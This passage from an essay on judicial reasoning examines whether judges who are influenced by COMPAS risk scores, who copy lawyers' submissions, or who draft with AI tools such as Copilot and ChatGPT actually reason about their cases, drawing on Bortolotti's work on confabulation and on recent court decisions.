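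It therefore matters why the judge did not know. Bortolotti describes several obstacles that keep people from the true explanation of a choice, and each has a counterpart in court. A judge may never have heard that seeing a number can influence a later estimate. She may have heard it at a training day but refuse to believe it applies to her, because she prides herself on being impartial. Or she may know the research but find it absurd that a nine on a chart could add a year to a burglary sentence.

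The judge who dismisses the research to protect her pride is the most culpable of these, because she has the evidence and puts it aside for a bad reason. A judge who dismisses it as implausible is easier to forgive, since it does sound implausible, but someone who sends people to prison should have a better reason. A judge who has never heard of the effect is hard to blame unless others in her position would have known about it.

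Horne has a fair defence. In 2013 he had a warning from the corrections department that the score was not meant to determine the severity of a sentence, but nobody had warned him that it might do so without his noticing. The five cautions that the Wisconsin Supreme Court later required do not cover this, because they all concern the tool. A judge could read all five and still have no reason to doubt her own account of how the tool affected her decision.

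Tracing also requires that a different choice would have helped. Warnings about COMPAS did not change bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, so a judge who skips the cautions is careless, but her carelessness probably did not add a year to the defendant's sentence. It is more serious if she chooses not to write down a provisional sentence before opening the assessment, because writing one takes a few minutes and would show her how the assessment changed her decision. A judge who knows about the risk and still doesn't do this is fairly similar to the captain who starts drinking in harbour.

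Two judges may be equally careless in this way even though only one has a defendant whose score is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such bad luck makes a person more blameworthy. The judge whose defendant was wrongly scored at least has more to answer for, because a man is spending a year in prison for no good reason and she could have prevented it.

### Whether it matters how the judge got there

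Many lawyers would say that how a judge actually reached a decision is irrelevant. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, cheerfully described his own method in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). In difficult cases, he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He compares himself with Judge Bridlegoose, a character in Rabelais who piles up both sides' papers and then throws dice, using his "little small dice" for hard cases. Hutcheson calls the opinion a judge writes afterwards an "apologia", and agrees with another writer that the judge's struggle is to state reasons that will "pass muster". He says that once the judge has decided, the path to the decision becomes "wholly lost to view".

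If Hutcheson is right, judges routinely find their reasons after deciding, and it would be unfair to single out Horne. But the kind of hunch Hutcheson describes comes from long attention to the whole case. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats good intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads a judge to the right path. Berger (2013), in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch*, is more cautious, and cites researchers who think intuition is only the recognition of a pattern already in memory, which can mislead as easily as it helps. If a judge broods over a file that includes a risk score of nine, the score may partly shape the hunch.

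Richard Wasserstrom offered a more careful defence in 1961. He separated discovery, which is how a judge reaches a decision, from justification, which is how the judge shows that the decision is right. A scientist who found a cancer vaccine by writing a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper and pulling one out of a hat would have used a ridiculous method, but the vaccine would still work if it passed its tests. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, explains that Wasserstrom hoped to settle an old quarrel with this distinction. Realists such as Hutcheson were describing discovery, while their opponents, who saw law as a matter of logic, were describing justification.

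Public decisions often seem to fit this picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a company selling low-sugar ones. The tax may still reduce child obesity, and that would be a good reason to keep it. Similarly, four years may be the right sentence for Reed even if the judge reached it badly.

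Wasserstrom's distinction between discovery and justification also gives Horne a partial defence against the charge of confabulation. "Why did you pass this sentence?" can be a request for a causal explanation or for a justification. Bortolotti accepts that people who take such a question as a request for justification are not trying to say what caused their choice. Horne's remarks in August 2013 were at least partly a justification, since the law required him to give one. But his statement in January 2015 that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS was a claim about causes, so this defence does not cover it.

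### A justification that could not fail

Wasserstrom's scientist can draw a formula from a hat because most of the thousand will fail the tests. There is no comparable test for a prison sentence. The law gave Horne a wide range, and his remarks about the shooting and the record would have supported four years or eight about as well as six. If a judge could have found respectable reasons for whatever sentence the score suggested, finding them is no evidence that the score was right.

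A judge's search for reasons to follow a risk score is a check on the score only because the search sometimes fails. Suppose that 100 defendants have high scores, that 30 of the scores are mistaken, and that a judge looks for reasons to support the longer sentence each score suggests. If she finds reasons in all 100 cases, 30% of the sentences she justifies follow a mistaken score, the same share as if she had not looked. Now suppose that she finds no reasons in 20 of the 30 mistaken cases and in five of the other 70, and drops the longer sentence in those 25 cases. Of the 75 longer sentences that remain, ten, or 13%, follow a mistaken score. The legal realist Jerome Frank assumed that the search would sometimes fail, because he thought that any sane judge who could find no satisfactory argument for a conclusion would abandon it and look for another.

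Even a judge who invents reasons after the fact could not find respectable ones for giving ten years to a first offender who stole a sandwich, whatever the risk score. Written reasons therefore protect defendants much better against outrageous sentences than against an extra year in the middle of the range, where a score is most likely to affect the sentence.

When good reasons support three years and four equally well, it matters how the judge chose between them. According to Silveira, Ronald Dworkin took a similar view of hard moral questions, holding that when people disagree deeply, one should ask whether the person deciding has done so responsibly, though he gave little guidance on how to tell. Silveira also doubts that discovery and justification are as separate as Wasserstrom supposed, because judges have to convince themselves before they convince anyone else. An honest search for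 reasons is part of reaching a decision if it happens before the decision, but the confabulating judge searched for reasons afterwards.

Bartosz Brożek tries out a bolder defence, that all human decisions are intuitive and the social setting makes them more or less rational. Judges do work among opposing lawyers, colleagues and appeal judges. But these people can correct only what they can see, and here they see only the stated reasons.

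The remaining defence is that the reasons will bind the judge next time. Hutcheson quotes the saying that "every opinion tends to become a law", and even invented reasons might make later sentences more consistent. Suppose another burglar comes before Reed's judge with the same two failures on probation and a score of three. If the reasons she gave in Reed's case bind her, this man should also get four years. If she is still following the score, he will get three years, and she will justify the difference by saying that he seemed sorry or had a job. Cases always differ in some way, so she can usually find such a detail.

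### The benefits of confabulation

Invented reasons might also come to guide a judge without any outside pressure. Bortolotti argues that confabulation, despite its costs, helps people see themselves as competent and consistent, which makes them more likely to persist with their goals and achieve them. She cites research on graduates looking for work, in which those who played down how much their preferences had changed were more likely to get desirable offers.

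One of Bortolotti's examples is close to sentencing. A company director hires Tim instead of Arya because of an unconscious bias, and explains that Tim was more confident and experienced. The explanation is false, but the director now thinks of herself as someone who values experience, and she may act on that at the next interview. Similarly, a judge who wrongly believes that she sentenced Reed for his failures on probation might begin to give such failures consistent weight. Her explanation would then be true of later cases, though not of Reed's. But Bortolotti accepts that this may not happen, and that people who say they chose stockings for their texture, for example, may not choose the softest pair next time.

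She also thinks that giving a reason, even a wrong one, allows other people to challenge it. In The Brains Blog's *Confabulation*, she discusses an objection from Elly Vintiadis about a woman who makes excuses for a violent husband. Where such violence is common, nobody is likely to question the excuses, so sharing them does her no good. In court, by contrast, lawyers are paid to question what people say, but they question the reason that the judge has stated. Tim and Arya's colleagues could compare the two applications and discover that Arya had just as much experience, whereas anyone who checks Reed's failures on probation will find that they happened.

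Confabulation also benefits the judge, who keeps her sense of herself as a competent decision-maker, while the harm falls on Reed, who serves the year. Bortolotti does not claim that the benefits cancel the harm, and her defence of confabulation relies partly on the claim that people who confabulate usually have no better explanation to offer. Even if the judge cannot tell what moved her, she could offer a better explanation by saying that she tried to decide on the offence and the record, that she had seen the score, and that she cannot be sure it had no effect. Saying this in open court would be uncomfortable and might well invite an appeal. It would also give Reed's lawyer a reason to check whose arrests were in the score.

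## Judgments copied from lawyers or drafted with AI

Some judges have issued reasons written by a lawyer, a member of staff or a chatbot, and the losing side has then asked an appeal court to decide whether the judge thought about the case at all. Appeal courts have required a great deal of evidence before finding that a judge did not.

### 321 paragraphs out of 368

A boy in British Columbia suffered brain damage at birth when his mother's uterus ruptured in hospital. According to the headnote of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), the trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment from the family's written closing arguments without saying so.

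The province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. Turnham (2011) reports in *Case Law Update* that the majority would not accept the copied text as the judge's own analysis.

The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice McLachlin started from the presumption that judges decide cases independently and impartially. In the passages quoted in BC Injury Law's *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court*, she held that copying defeats this presumption only if it would convince a reasonable, well-informed observer that the judge never "put her mind to the evidence and the issues" or reached an independent decision.

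McLachlin distinguished this copying from plagiarism. The main worry is that the judge may have had no reasons beyond the lawyer's, rather than that the judge took credit for the lawyer's prose. Naming the lawyer would not have helped, because attribution "tells us nothing" about whether the judge considered the issues, as she wrote in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever*.

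The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, changed the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words. The Supreme Court took this as evidence that he had thought about the case. It is good evidence that he thought about the points where he departed from the family's text, but weaker evidence that he thought about the 321 paragraphs he copied.

The Court then dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants, mostly because the evidence did not show that their alleged negligence had caused the injury. The trial judge's mistakes had favoured the side whose text he copied. This is less suspicious than it looks, because the defendants were challenging his findings and had no reason to point out mistakes in their own favour.

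The Alberta Court of Appeal had reached a different result six months earlier, in *University of Alberta v Chang*. The judgments under appeal consisted of passages pasted from both sides' written arguments. ABlawg (2012) reports that the court sent the matters back for new argument and "a proper adjudication". Pasting together two opposing arguments does not show why one of them won, even if copying from both sides seems fairer than copying from one.

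### What the loser is owed

In the same month as *Cojocaru*, the English Court of Appeal decided *Crinion v. IG Markets*. A father and son were disputing a debt of more than €2 million from financial trading. The trial judge, Simon Brown, wrote his judgment for IG Markets by lightly editing the Word file of its lawyer's closing argument. He kept the structure and headings, and about 94% of the judgment's wording came from the lawyer.

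The father and son argued that the judge seemed to have given up his core responsibility to think for himself, according to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for "plagiarism" of Counsel's closing submissions* (2013). Lord Justice Underhill called what the judge had done "thoroughly bad practice" and said he had never seen a whole judgment based on one side's submissions in this way. But the court dismissed the appeal with some hesitation, because the judge had added just enough of his own to show that he had considered the other side.

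Sir Stephen Sedley, another of the appeal judges, made a different criticism. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) quotes his view that the main function of a reasoned judgment is arguably "to explain to the unsuccessful party why they have lost". A judge who copies the winner's argument may fail to do this, even after thinking hard about the case, because the winner's lawyer wrote it to persuade the judge and had no duty to be fair to the loser.

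A judge can therefore fail to reason, which is the fault McLachlin's test concerns, or can reason but fail to answer the losing side, which is the fault Sedley's remark concerns. This distinction helps to explain why Lord Justice Longmore, the third judge in *Crinion*, wanted judges to acknowledge copied passages while McLachlin thought acknowledgement proved nothing. Acknowledgement lets the losing side know whose argument they are reading, even though it doesn't show that the judge thought about the passage.

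Both courts gave the trial judge considerable benefit of the doubt. One reason to do so is to avoid a long retrial. The Cojocaru trial had taken 30 days, and a new one would have meant hearing the medical evidence again years later. Resentencing someone like Loomis takes much less work, so an appeal court has less reason to be generous when it doubts a sentencing judge's account.

Horne would easily have passed both courts' tests, since he discussed the shooting and the record at length in his own words. The tests rely on signs in the text that a judge did not think, so they cannot detect a score's influence on a judge who did.

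### A tax judge who used Copilot

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a case in Britain's First-tier Tribunal, eleven taxpayers wanted the tax authority to hand over documents in a dispute worth about £15 million. The August decision was routine except for a section in which the judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI, mainly to summarise the documents before him. He had checked the summaries and treated them only as a first draft, and he had not used AI for legal research. The judiciary's guidance directed judges to a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

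He explained that the case was suitable because both sides had put their arguments in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material," and added that he had weighed the arguments and framed the order entirely himself.

McNall accepted responsibility for the decision, and he would have been responsible however much the AI had contributed, because his office made him the decision-maker. But his statement that the judgement was entirely his own is a factual claim that could be wrong. A summary that played down one of the taxpayers' better points, for example, could have influenced his view of the case even if every sentence in it was accurate, and omissions are harder to notice than errors.

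Still, McNall's claim is easier to believe than Horne's assurance, because McNall was describing work he had just done, while Horne was guessing what he would have done in other circumstances. The decision also supports McNall. He criticised the tax authority's search for documents, noting that its list omitted eight documents from 2002 that the taxpayers had. He refused one of the five categories of documents outright, and for two others he devised limits between the two sides' positions. A tool could have suggested all this, but one would not expect it from a judge who was merely approving a summary.

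Judges in McNall's position generally have no duty to disclose such preparatory work. By disclosing his, McNall told the losing side where to look for a mistake, much as Babler did when he named Zilly's score in open court.

### Two orders that judges withdrew

Two American federal judges had to explain their use of AI after lawyers found mistakes. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. Three weeks earlier, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey had issued a securities opinion containing invented quotations, some attributed to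 the defendants.

Both judges withdrew the documents. In October they answered questions from Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chair. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that his chambers had then released an early draft by "human error". Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the order, and that his chambers had posted it without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight".

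Neither judge blamed the software, and both accepted the duties of their office. Neals wrote that he took seriously his responsibility to ensure that his opinions were accurate and complete. Wingate wrote, "It is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited". But each spent more of his letter on how the draft was issued and what he had changed since. Neither said whether he had read the draft before it was issued, the most important fact for anyone asking whether he had decided the case.

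Neals also called the experience "unforeseeable". That is hard to accept, because he had already told his staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting, so he had evidently foreseen that they might. He may not have foreseen, though, that a draft would go out without the checks meant to catch it.

Wingate had earlier called the mistakes "clerical". He explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, as opposed to errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. This is close to Horne's assurance. Wingate was in effect claiming that he had a sound decision which the faulty draft had expressed badly. It may be true, but an order that describes people who are not in the case is poor evidence of it, and he took the order off the public record. He did so to stop people citing it, though this also made it harder for them to judge his explanation. (A copy survives as an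 exhibit to a later motion.)

Grassley told the Senate that blaming an intern or a clerk explained the errors but "ultimately doesn't matter", because judges issue orders in their own names (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). "The buck stops with them," he said, and he thanked the two judges for "finally accepting responsibility". The federal courts had already issued interim guidance, eleven days after Wingate's order. According to the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025), the guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and reminds them that they are accountable for all work done with its help.

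### Rules and appeals in 2026

Quebec's courts went further in September 2026, issuing joint guidelines after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision had cited cases that did not exist, though nobody had established that the judge used AI. Judges may use generative AI to correct or rephrase text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine the result or formulate reasons. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* quotes the courts' warning that "No error can be attributed to the tool used". The Cour supérieure du Québec's announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations. The Canadian Judicial Council updated its own guidelines the next month, sorting uses into permitted, limited and prohibited (Vernier, *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature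 trace la ligne rouge*, 2026).

Vernier (2026) explains in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* that the Quebec courts also distinguished two kinds of selection. AI may help with descriptive selection, which is reporting who said what and in what order, but judges must do normative selection themselves, which is deciding what is relevant or credible. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to summaries of legal arguments like the ones McNall used, because reducing forty pages to two means treating whatever is left out as less important.

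The *Cojocaru* test is more lenient than Lee (2026) assumes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, where she argues that a judgment written with AI would probably fail it. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld a judgment even though the judge had copied 87% of the text, and a losing party will rarely have such clear evidence that a judge used AI. Lee notes that the Quebec guidelines do not require judges to disclose their use of AI, so a false citation may be the only sign of it.

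A better reason to treat AI text more strictly than copied text is that neither side can answer an argument the judge gets privately from a chatbot. The hospital in *Cojocaru*, by contrast, had the chance to answer the family's arguments before the judge copied them. The Quebec guidelines partly address the problem with chatbots by advising judges not to ask AI for outside information or analysis that could affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

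The appeal decisions of 2026 mostly dealt with legal mistakes and did not settle who had done the reasoning. In Georgia, a judge in a race discrimination case signed an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. The order relied on at least one invented case. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the appeal court called the judge's failure to notice "regrettable" and sent part of the case back for a decision under the correct legal standard. The judge had adopted one side's text, which contained material nobody had checked.

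In Johannesburg, three judges upheld an acting judge's decision about where two separated parents' children should go to school, although his judgment had at least eleven false or inaccurate citations. One of the three, Ingrid Opperman, made no finding on whether he had used AI, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. But she wrote that if she could have concluded "the true decision-maker was a machine", she would have held that the court had infringed the losing side's rights. She referred him to the body that regulates lawyers (allAfrica's *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment*).

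A false citation is strong evidence that nobody looked up the cited case, but much weaker evidence about who chose the result, since a judge may decide a case carefully and then let someone else add the citations. False citations will also become rarer as AI tools get better at citing real cases. Judges who let a tool do their reasoning will then have abdicated just as much, but they will be harder to identify.

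### Reasons for a result already chosen

A judge sees a risk score before deciding and still has to find reasons for the sentence, whereas a drafting tool can supply those reasons after the judge has chosen the result.

UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI* describes a civil ruling in which a judge in Oristano, Sardinia, accidentally left part of a chatbot's reply. The fragment was an offer to word a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, in line with the approach already selected. The appeal court in Cagliari upheld the ruling, holding that the fragment did not prove that the judge had delegated the interpretation of the law, the assessment of the evidence or the final decision. The losing company has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court.

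The fragment helps the judge in one respect, because if the chatbot was putting a chosen approach into words, the judge had presumably chosen it. But it also suggests that the chatbot was offering to write the reasoning in that paragraph after the judge had made the choice. The Cagliari court was mainly concerned with who made the decision, whereas under the Quebec guidelines the judge should not have used the tool to formulate reasons even if the judge alone made the decision.

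Readers normally treat good reasons as some evidence that the judge reasoned, because good reasons are hard to write without thinking about the case. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 judges work through a case properly and 20 simply pick a side. If they all write their own reasons, perhaps 76 of the careful judges and 8 of the others produce reasons that fit the evidence. Careful judges then wrote 76 of the 84 convincing judgments, or 90%. Now suppose that a tool writes convincing reasons for all 100. A reader should still put the chance that a judge was careful at 80%, the same as before reading the reasons, because the judges who simply picked a side now have convincing reasons too.

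Drafting judgments with AI would weaken the Wisconsin rule that judges who cite a risk score must also explain their other reasons. A tool could write that explanation for almost any serious case in seconds, and the judge would satisfy the rule without having looked for the reasons or weighed them.

Looking for reasons is a check on a judge's decision because the judge sometimes can't find them, but a chatbot asked to justify a criminal sentence will almost always supply some. Judges can partly remedy this by also asking the chatbot for the best reasons for the opposite result. If a judge finds the two drafts equally persuasive, the first draft was no evidence that the decision was right.

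An appeal court can still check the tool's reasons for mistakes of law or fact, but it can do this equally well whether or not the judge considered those reasons.

### Making another person's reasons one's own

Judges might reply that they have always relied on other people's drafts. In many courts, law clerks, usually young lawyers, write the first draft of an opinion, which the judge then edits and signs. It seems arbitrary to let a judge adopt a clerk's reasons but not a chatbot's.

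A person can make a reason his own even if someone else thought of it first. A juror who acquits because the defence lawyer's argument persuaded him has acted on that argument as fully as if he had thought of it himself. For much of his judgment, the trial judge in *Cojocaru* may likewise have found the family's case convincing and seen no point in rewording it.

Reasons that a judge receives after deciding cannot have produced the decision, but they may still become her reasons for keeping to it. Similarly, someone who takes a job for the salary may stay because she has come to love the work. A judge can change her mind until she signs the order. If she reads the draft, understands the argument and would drop the result if the argument failed, she can honestly say that she stands by her decision for that reason, though she should not say that she reached it that way.

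So checking and adopting a draft can be enough, but only if the judge checks whether the reasons justify the result. Confirming that the cited cases exist is a much smaller task. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attach printed copies of the cases. This should catch invented citations, but a draft could pass both checks and still contain an argument the judge has never considered.

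A judge has to answer for a draft whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote it, but a clerk's draft is better evidence that somebody thought about the case. A clerk can read the whole file, warn the judge that an argument doesn't work, and explain later why she left something out. An AI specialist quoted by CBS News calls a chatbot "kind of a people pleaser", which is a weakness when the draft is supposed to test a decision. Clerks have some of the same weakness because they depend on the judge for a reference.

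If a judge says only "the appeal fails" and a clerk writes twenty pages explaining why, those pages are weak evidence of the judge's reasoning, however good the clerk is. In the experiments with Chinese judges discussed earlier, delegating the writing reinforced bias. McLachlin wrote in *Cojocaru* that putting reasons in their own words helps to ensure that judges have come to grips with the issues. Judges lose that benefit whether a clerk or a chatbot writes the draft.

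Judges could keep some of it by writing a short note before they ask anyone for a draft, recording which facts and arguments decided the case and where the losing side came closest to winning. This takes much less time than writing a full judgment. The judge can then compare the draft with the note. If the draft gives a reason missing from the note, she may still adopt that reason, but she will know it was not why she reached her decision.
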